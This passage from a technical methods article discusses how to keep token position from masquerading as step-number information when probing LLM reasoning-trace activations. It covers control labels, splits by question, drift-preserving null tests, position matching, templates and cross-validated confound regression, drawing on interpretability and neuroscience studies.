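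Later work questioned what control accuracy measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new probe that reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper traced the conflict to the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels. But if each word has its own tag, an activation that identifies the word also helps to predict the tag. A high control score can therefore come from the activations as well as from the probe's capacity to memorise.

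This complication becomes useful for studying position. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas attach the control labels to positions instead of words. Position here is the index of the generated token, or elapsed length t. They measure selectivity as a difference in AUROC instead of accuracy, and the real labels record whether each patch succeeded.

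One control assigns each position a random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within a position. The table shows averages over 25 tasks.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real probe, AUROC | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Control with one random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Control with real labels shuffled within a position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against random labels | 0.221 | 0.197 |
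| Selectivity against shuffled labels | 0.284 | 0.263 |

Selectivity against the shuffled labels was positive for all 50 probes, one for each pair of task and model. Selectivity against the random labels was negative for one probe, Qwen's on a task about judging causes, which had a real AUROC of only 0.52. Position therefore explains little of these probes' success. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and everything else that varies between questions, so some of the probes' advantage over the shuffled baseline could come from detecting questions on which patches often succeed.

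The shuffled control is a much better model for a study of step number than random labels are. Random labels change abruptly from one token to the next, so a probe can learn them only if it can distinguish token 57 from token 58. A step probe needs only an approximate value of t. If activations encoded position only to within 20 tokens, the probe would still fail on the random labels while predicting step number well.

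Selectivity will also be much smaller for step numbers than it was here. If a researcher shuffles the toy labels for Steps 3 and 4 among activations at the same t, a probe that reads t can still score 0.96, because the shuffled labels depend on t as strongly as the real ones. Even a perfect step probe then has a selectivity of only 0.04. A study should report the control score next to the selectivity, so that readers can see how high the selectivity could have been.

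An explicit position baseline receives t exactly, while a shuffled control probe has to extract it from the activations, as the real probe does. The control is therefore closer to what the real probe could have exploited, but a probe trained on noisy shuffled labels may not find all the position information in the activations. Running both guards against underestimating that information.

### Splitting by question

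Neighbouring tokens in a trace are not independent observations, because their activations depend on nearly the same text and they almost always belong to the same step. With 40-token steps, neighbours have the same label 39 times out of 40. If a study assigns tokens to the training and test sets at random, a classifier can copy the label of the most similar training activation and be right nearly every time, even if activations from the third steps of different traces have nothing in common. Linear probes memorise less easily, but with 4,096 coordinates they can still learn many quirks of individual traces.

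Mehrafarin and Konstas prevent this by dividing each task's questions into five groups and scoring each group with a probe trained on the other four. They also choose the regularization strength within the training groups. When a study samples several traces for one question, all of them belong in the same group. In the Qwen3-8B data of Jeong and colleagues, 14 of 608 questions occur in both the training and test sets. This overlap of about 2% is unlikely to explain an AUROC gap of 0.2, but it favours the activations over the position baseline, because a list of intervals can hardly identify a question.

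The number of tokens also overstates the amount of evidence. Mehrafarin and Konstas's 1.77 million Llama activations per layer come from only 9,120 questions. If each trace has m tokens and the quantity of interest has a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of the trace's average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent tokens. With 200 traces of 400 tokens and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is about 41, so 80,000 activations give an average about as precise as 2,000 independent ones would.

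Confidence intervals should come from resampling questions, keeping all the activations from each question together. Jeong and colleagues resampled spans instead. Several spans can come from one trace, so their intervals may be too narrow.

### Null distributions that keep the slow drift

To get a p-value, researchers often shuffle the labels and recompute the score many times to see how high it gets by chance. Shuffling token by token underestimates this for a reasoning trace, because step labels come in long runs and activations drift slowly. Two slowly changing series can line up by accident over a long stretch, which scrambled labels almost never do.

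Neuroscientists have dealt with this problem for years, because firing rates drift during a recording. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical study that correlated the activity of mouse neurons with cryptocurrency prices. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* examines neurons that seemed to encode how much an animal valued each of its options. Standard tests also classified simulated random walks as value neurons, more often when the walks drifted more. The tests assumed that trials were independent, so they underestimated how much the test statistic would vary by chance.

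Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, proposes a remedy that leaves the drift intact. The test slides one series along the other, recomputes the association at every offset, and checks whether the association is unusually strong at the true alignment. With 19 shifts in each direction, the cautious version reports a relationship at the 5% level only if the association is stronger at the true alignment than at all 38 others. Harris simulated 1,000 pairs of unrelated series that changed state slowly. A standard test usually found a relationship, while the shift test found one in 10 of the 1,000 pairs. The shift test also detected 869 of 1,000 real relationships.

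In a circular shift, labels that slide off the end of the trace return at the beginning. This preserves the labels and nearly all of their runs. But the proof behind the shift test requires one of the series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same throughout. Step numbers are not stationary because they only rise, and neither are activations that encode position.

In a five-step trace, moving the labels by one step turns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 into 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and their correlation with order drops from 1 to 0. Moving them by two gives 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 and a correlation of −0.5. A probe that reads only t will score higher on the true labels than on any shifted version, so it would wrongly pass the test. Circular shifts can show that a match is more than a coincidence between two slowly changing series, but they do not rule out position as the explanation. They suit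 labels that can occur anywhere in a trace, such as whether a step began within the last five tokens.

False labels for step numbers have to rise along the trace as the real ones do. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (2020), Harris compared several methods on simulated drifting signals. The best results came when the experimenter generated one of the signals at random or used several recordings made under the same conditions, with linear shifts as the fallback. Reasoning traces are easy to collect, so a study can have hundreds of comparable recordings.

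*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, which draws on recordings from 139 mice, uses a version of this idea for wheel movements. It pairs the neural activity from one session with movements from other sessions, called "imposter" sessions, which usually come from another mouse. It repeats the full decoding procedure 100 times on such pairs and compares the scores with the score from the real pairing.

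The equivalent for reasoning is to keep one trace's activations and pair each token with the step label at the same position in another trace. Both sets of labels rise at about the same rate, so position predicts them equally well. At token 100, 80% of toy traces are on Step 3, so a predictor that uses only t picks Step 3 and is right 80% of the time, whether the labels are real or borrowed. A probe that decodes the step perfectly is right 100% of the time on the real labels but only 66% on borrowed ones, because two toy traces are on the same step at token 100 only 66% of the time. Retraining the probe for each set of borrowed labels, as the mouse study does, is even fairer because it lets the probe use whatever position information the activations contain.

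Donor traces need to be at least as long as the trace their labels are applied to, and they should come from similar problems. If the problems differ in difficulty, a probe could score higher on the true labels than on the donor labels just because hard problems have longer steps. If suitable donors are scarce, a researcher can build false labels by drawing step lengths at random from the study's own traces and placing them end to end. With 199 sets of false labels, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005.

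The whole procedure is worth testing on data that contain no step signal. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* did this for neurons by simulating firing rates in which each value depended partly on the previous one, tuned to match the real recordings, and counting how often each test gave a false positive. A study of reasoning could keep its real step labels and replace each activation with a smooth function of t plus slowly varying noise. About 5% of such datasets should be significant at the 5% level. If many more are, the test is still detecting position effects and counting them as step effects.

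## Comparing activations at the same position

Matching removes position from the comparison by using only activations from the same position in their traces. A study can do this instead of measuring how well position predicts the step number. If a difference between steps remains, elapsed length can't explain it.

### How to match

Elapsed length t is the best coordinate for matching because it is the position measure most closely tied to step number. If prompt lengths vary, matched activations should also have similar prompt lengths, so that their absolute positions are similar too. Relative progress is a poor choice. With 40-token steps, Step 3 of a five-step trace and Step 5 of a ten-step trace both begin 40% of the way through, but at t = 80 and t = 160, so a probe that uses only t would separate them perfectly.

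The study then needs a tolerance, the largest difference in t allowed. In the toy traces, t alone separates Step 3 from Step 4 with an AUROC of 0.96. Narrowing the comparison to a window around token 100 lowers that score as follows.

| Activations compared | AUROC of t alone, Step 3 against Step 4 |
|---|---|
| All | 0.96 |
| Tokens 80 to 120 | 0.88 |
| Tokens 95 to 105 | 0.64 |
| Tokens 99 to 101 | 0.53 |

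If positions are matched only to within a window as wide as a whole step, most of the confound remains, because Step 3 tends to start near the early end of the window and Step 4 near the late end. The window should therefore be much narrower than a linear probe's error in predicting position t from the activations.

Next, the study pairs each Step 3 activation with a Step 4 activation whose position is within the tolerance, using each activation at most once. The two always come from different traces, since Step 4 starts later than Step 3 in any single trace. If the study sampled several traces per question, pairing activations from the same question also controls for difficulty.

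Testing the original probe on the pairs shows whether its success depended on position. Training a new probe on some of the pairs and testing it on pairs from other questions shows whether the activations contain information other than position that identifies the step.

Before doing either, the researcher should check that the matched groups have similar averages for t, prompt length, final length and problem difficulty, and similar tokens at the points where the study reads activations. A position-only baseline fitted to the matched data should score close to 0.5.

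Traces compared at the same token position but at different steps always differ in average step length. At token 100, a trace about to begin Step 3 contains two steps averaging 50 tokens, while a trace about to begin Step 4 contains three averaging about 33. A probe could separate the two groups by detecting a terse style. Tighter matching can't remove this difference, because token position and the average step length so far together determine the step number.

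Testing the same probe at another position can show whether it relies on pace. A trace with 50-token steps is about to begin Step 3 at token 100 and, if it is long enough, Step 5 at token 200. A probe that detects only pace would give the same output at both points.

### How many examples survive

Matching can discard most of the data, so a study should report how many pairs remain for each comparison. The table shows the largest share of activations that a study could pair at equal t in the toy traces, and in a version where step lengths have a standard deviation of 30 tokens instead of 10. (The calculation treats starting points as normally distributed, which is only approximate for the more variable steps.)

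| Steps compared | Standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 20% | 66% |
| 2 and 4 | 0.3% | 31% |
| 2 and 5 | under 0.01% | 17% |

With the original step lengths, 1,000 traces provide about 200 pairs for Steps 3 and 4, three for Steps 2 and 4, and probably none for Steps 2 and 5. The pairs for Steps 3 and 4 combine the slowest traces at Step 3 with the fastest at Step 4, so the result may not apply to traces of ordinary pace.

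If Step 2 never occurs near token 300, no method can compare Steps 2 and 8 there. Matching exposes the problem because it finds no pairs. Regression on position, the main alternative, would still return an estimate, but that estimate would depend on the assumption that the pattern seen at other positions holds near token 300.

Comparing neighbouring steps does not solve the problem either. A study might compare Steps 2 and 3 near token 60, Steps 3 and 4 near token 100, and so on up to Step 8. Adding those differences gives the difference between Steps 2 and 8 only if each difference would be the same at every position. The study can't test that assumption at positions where the steps don't overlap.

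### A test with five position bins

Jeong and colleagues used wide bins instead of pairs to test their probes for reasoning operations. They divided held-out spans from Qwen3-8B into five bins according to where each span began as a fraction of the trace. They scored their existing probe within each bin by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), using up to 20 spans per operation and leaving out operations with fewer than 10.

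| Part of the trace | Operations tested | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 7 | 0.973 | 0.898 | 0.143 |
| Second fifth | 5 | 0.930 | 0.808 | 0.200 |
| Third fifth | 5 | 0.947 | 0.836 | 0.200 |
| Fourth fifth | 5 | 0.916 | 0.769 | 0.200 |
| Last fifth | 5 | 0.927 | 0.798 | 0.200 |

The five AUROCs average 0.939, almost the same as the 0.937 the probe scored across all positions. If the probe had relied mainly on relative position, its scores should have dropped within the bins. The comparison is inexact because each bin contains only five to seven of the eight operations, but the result is good evidence that the probe detects more than how far through the trace a span begins.

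The bins are wide enough for position to retain some influence, since a fifth of a 2,000-token trace is 400 tokens, enough for several operations in their usual order. Jeong and colleagues do not report how well position predicts the operation within each bin. They could calculate this from their existing data, because their position-only baseline used intervals a tenth as wide.

Absolute position also varies within a bin of relative position, because traces differ in length. If some operations are more common in long traces, a probe could use absolute position to help identify them, even when the bin is narrow.

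The samples are small as well. An AUROC of about 0.92 for one operation has a standard error of roughly 0.04 with 20 positive and 80 negative examples, and roughly 0.06 with half as many of each. Averaging over operations reduces the error, but the differences between bins could still be due to chance.

The same test would not work for step numbers. If every trace had five equal steps, each bin would contain the start of exactly one step, leaving nothing to compare.

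Dividing results by position does not always control for position. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) found that the success rate of patching fell steadily from the first quarter of the trace to the last. This is a trend along the trace, not a comparison of activations at the same position, which the within-position shuffle in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* provides.

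### Loosening the tie before collecting traces

Researchers can often create overlap by changing how they collect the traces. Each way of doing this also changes something besides position.

| Manipulation | What it separates from step number | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of varied length | Elapsed length | Wording and the amount of work in each step |
| Filler between steps | Elapsed length | The preceding text and the computation available |
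| Prompts of varied length | Absolute position only | The text before the question |
| The same operation at different steps | The type of operation | The number of earlier results |

A prompt can vary step length by asking for some steps in a single line and others in full. In the toy traces, raising the standard deviation of step length from 10 to 30 tokens lowers the AUROC for distinguishing Step 3 from Step 4 by token position t alone from 0.96 to about 0.72. A perfect step probe could then beat position by about 0.28 instead of 0.04, so a real step signal would be much easier to detect.

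Varying the length of each step independently does little to reduce the correlation between step number and token position in long traces, because long and short steps average out. Varying step length between whole traces avoids this. If half the traces have 20-token steps and half have 60-token steps, the correlation is 0.76 for five-step traces and about 0.71 for very long ones. However, step number at a given position then depends on a difference in style between traces, which a probe may detect.

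**Filler between steps.** If a researcher adds 40 tokens of filler before Step 3 in half of the toy traces, Step 3 in those traces begins at token 120 on average, as Step 4 does in the others. The researcher could then pair about 90% of these activations by position, instead of 20%. But only the Step 3 activations in these pairs would have filler before them, so a probe could identify the step by detecting the filler. Putting some filler in every trace and varying the amount makes this harder, although the amount still differs between matched steps.

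Filler may also give the model time to compute. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the layout fixed by having a model solve logic problems while writing exactly 15 asterisks in place of the working for each operation. The model's computation continued without the written working, and the truth values each operation needed still became easier to separate in the activations as the model worked on it. An activation after filler may therefore reflect more processing than an activation at the same step without filler.

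Adding unrelated text before the question is a useful check on a probe for step number, although it can't separate step number from elapsed length. If 200 extra prompt tokens shift the probe's estimate by a step, the probe is responding to absolute position or to the added text. Repeating the test with different texts of the same length can distinguish between the two.

A researcher could write problems in which the same multiplication is the second step in some and the fifth in others. This prevents a probe from identifying Step 5 by the kind of work usually done there. The design controls for token position only if step lengths also vary, and the multiplication still has more results before it when it comes fifth.

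No design can change step number alone at a fixed t, because a trace that reaches a later step by token 100 must contain shorter steps, less filler or both. The best safeguard is to use two designs with different side effects. For example, researchers can train a probe on matched pairs from traces with varied step lengths and test it on matched pairs from traces with filler. A probe that learned to recognise terse writing should fail this test if the writing style is the same throughout the filler traces.

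### One probe for each token position

Templates keep position fixed, so there is no need to search for pairs. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models short arithmetic problems such as A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?. Problems at the same difficulty level differed only in their digits, letters and plus or minus signs. Three worked examples showed the model how to set out its solution, so each part of the solution came at the same token position in every problem.

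Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each combination of token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. Each probe predicted its variable's value, such as 5 for B in the example above. Since all of a probe's activations came from the same position, position could not help it distinguish a 5 from a 6.

For Qwen2.5-7B on problems of this form, the best probe for B was 50.5% accurate before the written solution began and 100% accurate during it. Accuracy first exceeded 90% in the equation that states B's value. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the model works out such values while writing the solution. Token position can't provide B's value, but it could affect how easily a linear probe can read it, because the accuracies before and during the solution come from different probes at different positions.

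The design can't test whether activations encode step number, because the step number at any given token position in the template is the same in every problem. Testing this would require at least two templates that reach different steps at the same token position, for example by writing some equations in a longer form. Those templates would again differ in pace or wording.

Fixing position also leaves other confounds in place. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used the same kind of probes. In its April 2025 revision, the best probe for B on the same type of problem was 99.7% accurate before the written solution began, compared with 50.5% in the 2026 version. The earlier version concluded that models solve one-step subproblems before they start writing, but the later version contradicts this.

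The difference most likely arose because the researchers changed how they divided the data. In 2026, they kept expressions such as 1+2 from appearing in both the training and test problems, so that probes could not memorise the answers. The earlier version required only that whole problems be unique, so a probe could have learned which digits go with which answer even if the model had not done the calculation. Other details may also have changed between the versions, but the position of the activations can't explain the difference, because both versions kept it fixed.

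### Aligning activations to a computation

Event alignment measures time from something that happens in the trace, such as the calculation of a result. In Chun and colleagues' main task, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluated nested true-or-false expressions, working through up to 31 operations in numerical order. For each operation it wrote a header, a line of logic and a result. The researchers read activations at the end of these markers, before the result appeared.

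At each marker, they divided the activations from 256 expressions according to whether the operation's result was true or false. They then measured how easily a flat boundary could separate the two groups, using a quantity called manifold capacity:

α = 2 / N*

Here N* is the number of dimensions a random projection of the activations needs to keep the two groups separable. A higher capacity means the groups are easier to separate.

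Chun and colleagues then aligned the measurements for all operations to the moment when the model computed each result, and averaged them. Capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote the result and fell soon afterwards. It rose again, but less, when a later operation needed that result. Linear probe accuracy declined much more slowly, staying above 90% for the next two operations.

Slow drift with position does not explain these peaks well. The operations are spread across the whole trace, and a quantity that drifts by one unit every 1,000 tokens changes by only 0.02 units over a 20-token window. Such drift would produce a gentle slope in the aligned average, not a peak at every computation.

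However, alignment does not control for position within a step. The header, logic and result always come in the same order, so a signal tied to this layout would repeat at every operation. Chun and colleagues partly addressed this with a task in which the model checked an applicant against eligibility rules in ordinary sentences, with only a short label at the start of each line. The same peaks appeared, but the model was less accurate and still took the items in a fixed order.

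The aligned average does not show whether the activations encode step number, because it combines operations from different steps, such as the fourth and the twentieth, and averages out their differences. To study step number, researchers have to align the operations and then compare them with one another.

In one such comparison, Chun and colleagues found that the same direction separated true from false for all operations just before the result. At the logic line, only the operations at the bottom of the tree shared a direction, and the others mostly had separate ones. An operation's number, place in the tree, step number and position in the trace all changed together, so the separate directions are not clear evidence of a step code. Assigning the numbers at random and varying the order of the solution, where the tree allows it, would begin to separate these factors.

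### Matching on several variables at once

Each additional matching variable reduces the number of matched pairs. In the toy traces, matching Steps 3 and 4 on t leaves about 200 pairs per 1,000 traces. Also matching on final length T, which fixes relative progress and remaining length, leaves about 70. Matching on prompt length, difficulty and boundary token would reduce the number further.

Matching on one variable can also create a difference in another. Jia and Mu (2026) give an example in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, though their experiment measured behaviour, not activations. They took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, introduced an error into one step, deleted the text after it and had the model continue. They then recorded how often the error led to a wrong final answer.

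| Continuations | Error at 25% of the trace | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.5% | 27.4% | 22.5% |
| Three or four steps remaining | 29.4% | 23.1% | 30.6% |

Across all continuations, later errors were less likely to affect the answer, possibly because fewer steps remained to carry the error forward. Consistent with this, the rate at which errors affected the answer rose from 19.7% with one or two steps left to 41.0% with nine or more. But among continuations with three or four steps left, errors at the 75% mark were the most likely to affect the answer.

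Jia and Mu describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within subgroups. In the strict version the trend reverses in every subgroup, but they give the breakdown for only one range of remaining steps. They attribute most of the late rise to BBH, the hardest of their three datasets. Among errors at the 75% mark with three or four steps left, the rate was 38.1% for BBH, 25.9% for the multiple-choice questions in MMLU and 4.8% for GSM8K.

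They also suggest that these late errors tend to come from short solutions, but the arithmetic implies longer ones. If three or four steps remain at the 75% mark, the whole solution has about 12 to 16 steps, whereas if the same number remain at the 25% mark, it has only four or five. Holding remaining steps fixed therefore means comparing short solutions with long ones, which may come from different kinds of problems. The same is true of tokens, since the position t and the number of remaining tokens r together determine the total length T.

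Jia and Mu say that their samples, 21,238 continuations in total, are too small for a detailed analysis of position, remaining steps and difficulty together. Dividing the continuations by three positions, five ranges of remaining steps and the 48 datasets, subjects and subtasks in their breakdown would make 720 groups, averaging about 30 continuations each. A rate of 28% estimated from 30 independent continuations has a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points, larger than the 11-point difference between early and late errors in the full data.

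## Removing position by regression

Residualization keeps every activation, including those that matching discards because they have no partner at the same position. The researcher predicts each coordinate of an activation from the token's position, subtracts the prediction, and trains the probe on the remainder, called the residual. The result depends on how well the prediction captures the effect of position.

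### The procedure

The procedure needs the same data as a position-only baseline, again split by question.

1. On the training traces, fit a curve to each coordinate, so that h = f(t, P) + e, where e is the part that position does not predict.
2. Subtract the fitted f from both the training and the test activations.
3. Train the probe on the training residuals and score it on the test residuals.

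One least-squares calculation fits the curves for all 4,096 coordinates. Let H hold the training activations, one per row, and let C hold the position terms for the same rows: a constant, the pieces of a spline in t, and P. The coefficients are

B = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀH

and the residuals are H − CB. For the test activations, H and C change but B stays the same. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, proposed this version of the method for brain scans. *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain encodes familiar people and places, used it to remove the effect of name length from brain activity.

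As in the baseline, the position terms should include both t and P. Suppose a coordinate equals t exactly and the researcher regresses it on absolute position alone. In the toy traces, this leaves 21% of the coordinate's variance when prompt lengths have a standard deviation of 30 tokens, and 42% when the standard deviation is 50 tokens. In both cases, all of the remaining variance is due to position.

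A limited search found no published study that regresses position out of reasoning-trace activations. Jeong and colleagues, for example, used a position-only classifier and position bins instead. Evidence on how the method behaves therefore comes from other fields and worked examples.

### Why the curve must come from training traces

Snoek and colleagues predicted gender from brain scans of 217 people while removing the effect of brain size. When they residualized the whole dataset before splitting it, the classifier often did significantly worse than chance. Fitting the regression inside each training fold instead kept performance above chance, though lower than without any correction.

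Scores below chance arise because the regression links the training and test sets. If the confound nearly duplicates the label, regressing it out across the whole dataset makes each coordinate's covariance with the label nearly zero. Suppose a coordinate has a covariance of +0.02 with the label in the 80% of examples used for training. The other 20% must then have a covariance of about −0.08 to cancel it. The probe learns a positive relationship and applies it to data where the relationship is negative.

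In simulations with no real signal, Snoek and colleagues found that this bias grew with the number of coordinates and with the correlation between confound and label. With 1,000 coordinates and a perfect correlation, the classifier got every example wrong. A step study is close to this worst case, since it has thousands of coordinates and the correlation in the toy traces is 0.97. Using many more traces than coordinates should weaken the bias.

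Researchers can mistake the bias for a successful control, because they expect the score to fall. Snoek and colleagues suspect that this happened in a 2013 study by Todd and colleagues, who could no longer decode which rule a person was following after they removed reaction time. A later study that handled reaction time differently found widespread decoding.

Snoek and colleagues also criticise a method similar to matching, in which the researcher drops examples until confound and label are no longer significantly correlated. On one type of scan this left 117 of the 217 people, and performance was often higher than before. The dropped people were harder to classify from their scans than those kept. Matching steps on t could inflate a probe's score in the same way, so a study that matches should also score its probe on the discarded activations. The version published in *NeuroImage* in 2019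 concludes that, of the methods tested, only cross-validated confound regression appears to control for confounds appropriately.

Even if f is fitted only on training traces, training and test residuals differ slightly, because f fits the activations it was computed from more closely. Suppose f is a set of bin averages, one bin holds five training activations, and activations in that bin scatter around the true average with variance V. After subtraction, the training residuals in that bin have a variance of 0.8V and the test residuals 1.2V. With 500 training activations per bin the difference is negligible, but bins at late positions often hold few.

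Cross-fitting removes most of this difference. The researcher divides the training questions into, for example, five groups and residualizes each group's activations with a curve fitted on the other four. The researcher then residualizes the test activations with a curve fitted on all the training questions. Every residual therefore comes from a curve fitted without that activation.

### Residualizing the step number as well

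Subtracting position from the activations does not change the label, step number k, which still depends heavily on position t. Suppose one coordinate of the activation equals k exactly. After regression on t, it contains only the part of k that t does not predict. In the toy traces, a linear regression of k on this residual has an R² of only 0.06, even though the original coordinate encoded k perfectly, because position accounts for the other 94% of the variance in k.

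The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem shows how to correct the score for position. A least-squares regression of k on the activation and position together gives the same weights on the activation as regressing the activation on position, regressing k on position, and then regressing the residuals of k on the residuals of the activation. The R² of this last regression measures how much of the variation in step number that position leaves unexplained can be predicted from the activation. In the example, the two sets of residuals are identical, so R² is 1.

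Using the original k in the last stage gives the same weights but a lower R². Residualizing the label is therefore necessary when a study reports explained variance, but not when only the probe's direction is needed. The curve for the label should use the same position terms and also be fitted on the training traces. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* took this approach to the personal characteristics it predicted from brain scans, such as fluid intelligence. The theorem is exact only for ordinary least squares on the data used for fitting, so it holds only approximately for a probe with a penalty on its weights or a score on held-out traces.

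Subtraction makes no sense for a classifier whose labels are categories such as "Step 3". The equivalent is to compare a classifier given both position and the residualized activations with one given position alone, which measures the conditional gain described earlier. Snoek and colleagues warn that adding the confound to a classifier's inputs does not by itself control for it, because the accuracy then includes whatever the confound contributes.

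### Removing too little

The function f is usually a straight line, but a line removes only the part of an activation that changes in proportion to t. Suppose every step has 40 tokens and a coordinate equals log₂(1 + t/40), which rises quickly at first and then more slowly.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
| Activation | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.32 |
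| Straight-line fit | 0.25 | 0.82 | 1.38 | 1.95 | 2.51 |
| Residual | −0.25 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.19 |

The line explains 95% of the variance, and the residual has no correlation with t. But the five residuals all differ, so a flexible probe can still identify every step from position alone. A linear probe that computes a separate score for each step can also do this, because each step's score can be the highest over a different range of the coordinate. With realistic noise, Steps 2 and 3 would be hard to tell apart, but Steps 1 and 5 would still stand out from the middle of the trace.

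Adding a t² term reduces the largest residual to 0.07, but the five values remain distinct. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* included squared age among its confounds for similar reasons. A spline with enough pieces leaves almost no residual. Position bins also work if they are narrow. In a 10-token bin centred on token 80, the coordinate still rises by 0.12 from one end to the other, and subtracting the bin's average does not remove that slope.

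A simple test for leftover position is to train a second probe to predict t from the residuals and score it on held-out traces. This probe should be as flexible as the step probe, since a linear regression would detect no position in the table's residuals.

### Removing too much

The opposite failure occurs when the activation encodes the step and the regression attributes the step's effect to position. In the toy traces, a coordinate that encodes only k keeps 6% of its variance after regression on t, even though it carries information about position only through the step. A spline removes slightly more, leaving about 4%. More varied step lengths reduce this problem, as they did with matching.

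| Coordinate equal to k, regressed on t | Step lengths with standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance left | 6% | 36% |
| AUROC, Step 3 against Step 4, before regression | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC after regression | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Traces needed, relative to k and t being unrelated | 17 times | 2.8 times |

The AUROCs come from the residualized coordinate alone, with the original step labels. The activation here encoded only the step, yet regressing out position lowered the probe's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.54, which looks like a clear case of a confound. The last row gives the increase in sample size needed to estimate the effect of k as precisely as if k and t were uncorrelated.

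Noise makes the loss worse. If the coordinate also has random noise with a standard deviation of one step, step number explains 67% of its variance before the regression. After it, the remaining part of step number explains about 11% of the remaining variance, or 42% with the more varied step lengths.

A null result after residualization can therefore mean that the activations contain no step information beyond position, or that the study had too little power to find it. Planting a known signal helps to distinguish these cases. The researcher adds a small vector, multiplied by the step index k, to the real activations, repeats the whole procedure, and finds the smallest signal that it reliably detects. If a signal large enough to identify the step perfectly in the raw activations disappears after residualization, the null result is not evidence about whether the model encodes steps.

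Another option is to learn f from text without steps, such as the windows of ordinary documents used in the earlier diagnostics, placed after the same prompts. A coordinate that encodes only k should then have a flat curve, so subtracting it would leave the step signal intact. This works only if position affects activations the same way in both kinds of text. It may not, since Guo and colleagues found that a head can be dormant on prose and active on code. Any mismatch would leave some of the position effect in the residuals.

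Success after residualization has the same limit as success after matching. The residual of k is how much higher or lower a trace's step number is than usual for its position, and a probe could predict that by detecting a terse style.

### How regression can leak position to a nonlinear probe

Residualization can even make position easier to decode. Suppose a coordinate takes only the values 0 and 1, and averages 0.50 in one position bin and 0.51 in the next. It is nearly useless for telling the bins apart. Subtracting each bin's average turns its values into −0.50 and 0.50 in the first bin and −0.51 and 0.49 in the second, so a decision tree can now identify the bin every time.

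Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) showed on real data in *Confound-leakage* that regressing out a confound can make it easier to predict from the features. They used the label itself as the confound, since no confound could be stronger. In a dataset about whether bank customers would take up a savings product, a small decision tree had an AUROC of 0.75 on the original features and 0.98 after the regression, which should have removed all information about the label. When they first shuffled the features so that they could not predict the label, the AUROC was 0.52 without the regression and 0.98 with it.

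They fitted the regression on training data only, so this problem differs from the one Snoek and colleagues found. After the regression, performance rose on eight of ten datasets for decision trees, seven each for random forests and small neural networks, and five for support vector machines with a curved boundary. When the confounds were only partly correlated with the label, performance rose on five of the ten.

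Activations take many more than two values, but models often compute them in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Subtracting a smooth curve shifts these rounded values by amounts that depend on t, so the later digits of a residual could encode position. Hamdan and colleagues also found leakage with strongly skewed features but not with normally distributed ones, so massive activations may be another source. A linear probe is safer after residualization because it can make little use of these small differences.

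Hamdan and colleagues' shuffling test is easy to apply here. The researcher shuffles each coordinate across all activations, residualizes the shuffled values on t, and trains the step probe on the result. A score above chance shows that the procedure itself adds information about the step. A score at chance suggests that there is no such leak but doesn't prove it, since the test missed the leak in one of their simulations.

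### A published example with prompt length

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, applied residualization to a language model, though not to its reasoning steps. Di Cicco tested whether activations could predict if Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's first attempt at a programming task would pass the task's tests. Each task supplied one activation, taken at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the possible confound was prompt length.

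The dataset had 444 tasks, and the model passed 40.1% of them on the first attempt. For each of 50 random train-test splits, Di Cicco regressed all 2,560 activation coordinates on prompt length using the training tasks, then subtracted the fitted lines from the training and test activations.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.881 |
| Activations with prompt length removed | 0.842 |
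| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

The regression removed only the linear effect of length, so the residuals may still contain some information about it, but that information can't explain the result. Di Cicco also trained a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a small neural network on length alone, and none scored above 0.657. A probe that recovered the exact length from the residuals would therefore still fall far short of 0.842. A step study can't rule out leftover position information this way, because t alone separates Steps 3 and 4 of the toy traces with an AUROC of 0.96. Even a small amount of information about t in the residuals could account for a high score.

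If harder tasks have longer descriptions, the regression also removed some information about difficulty, so the drop of 0.039 may overstate how much the original probe relied on length. The 0.842 could still come from other properties of the task, such as its topic, which the regression left in place. Di Cicco reports a 95% interval of ±0.010 for this figure, but all 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

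### Concept erasure compared with regression

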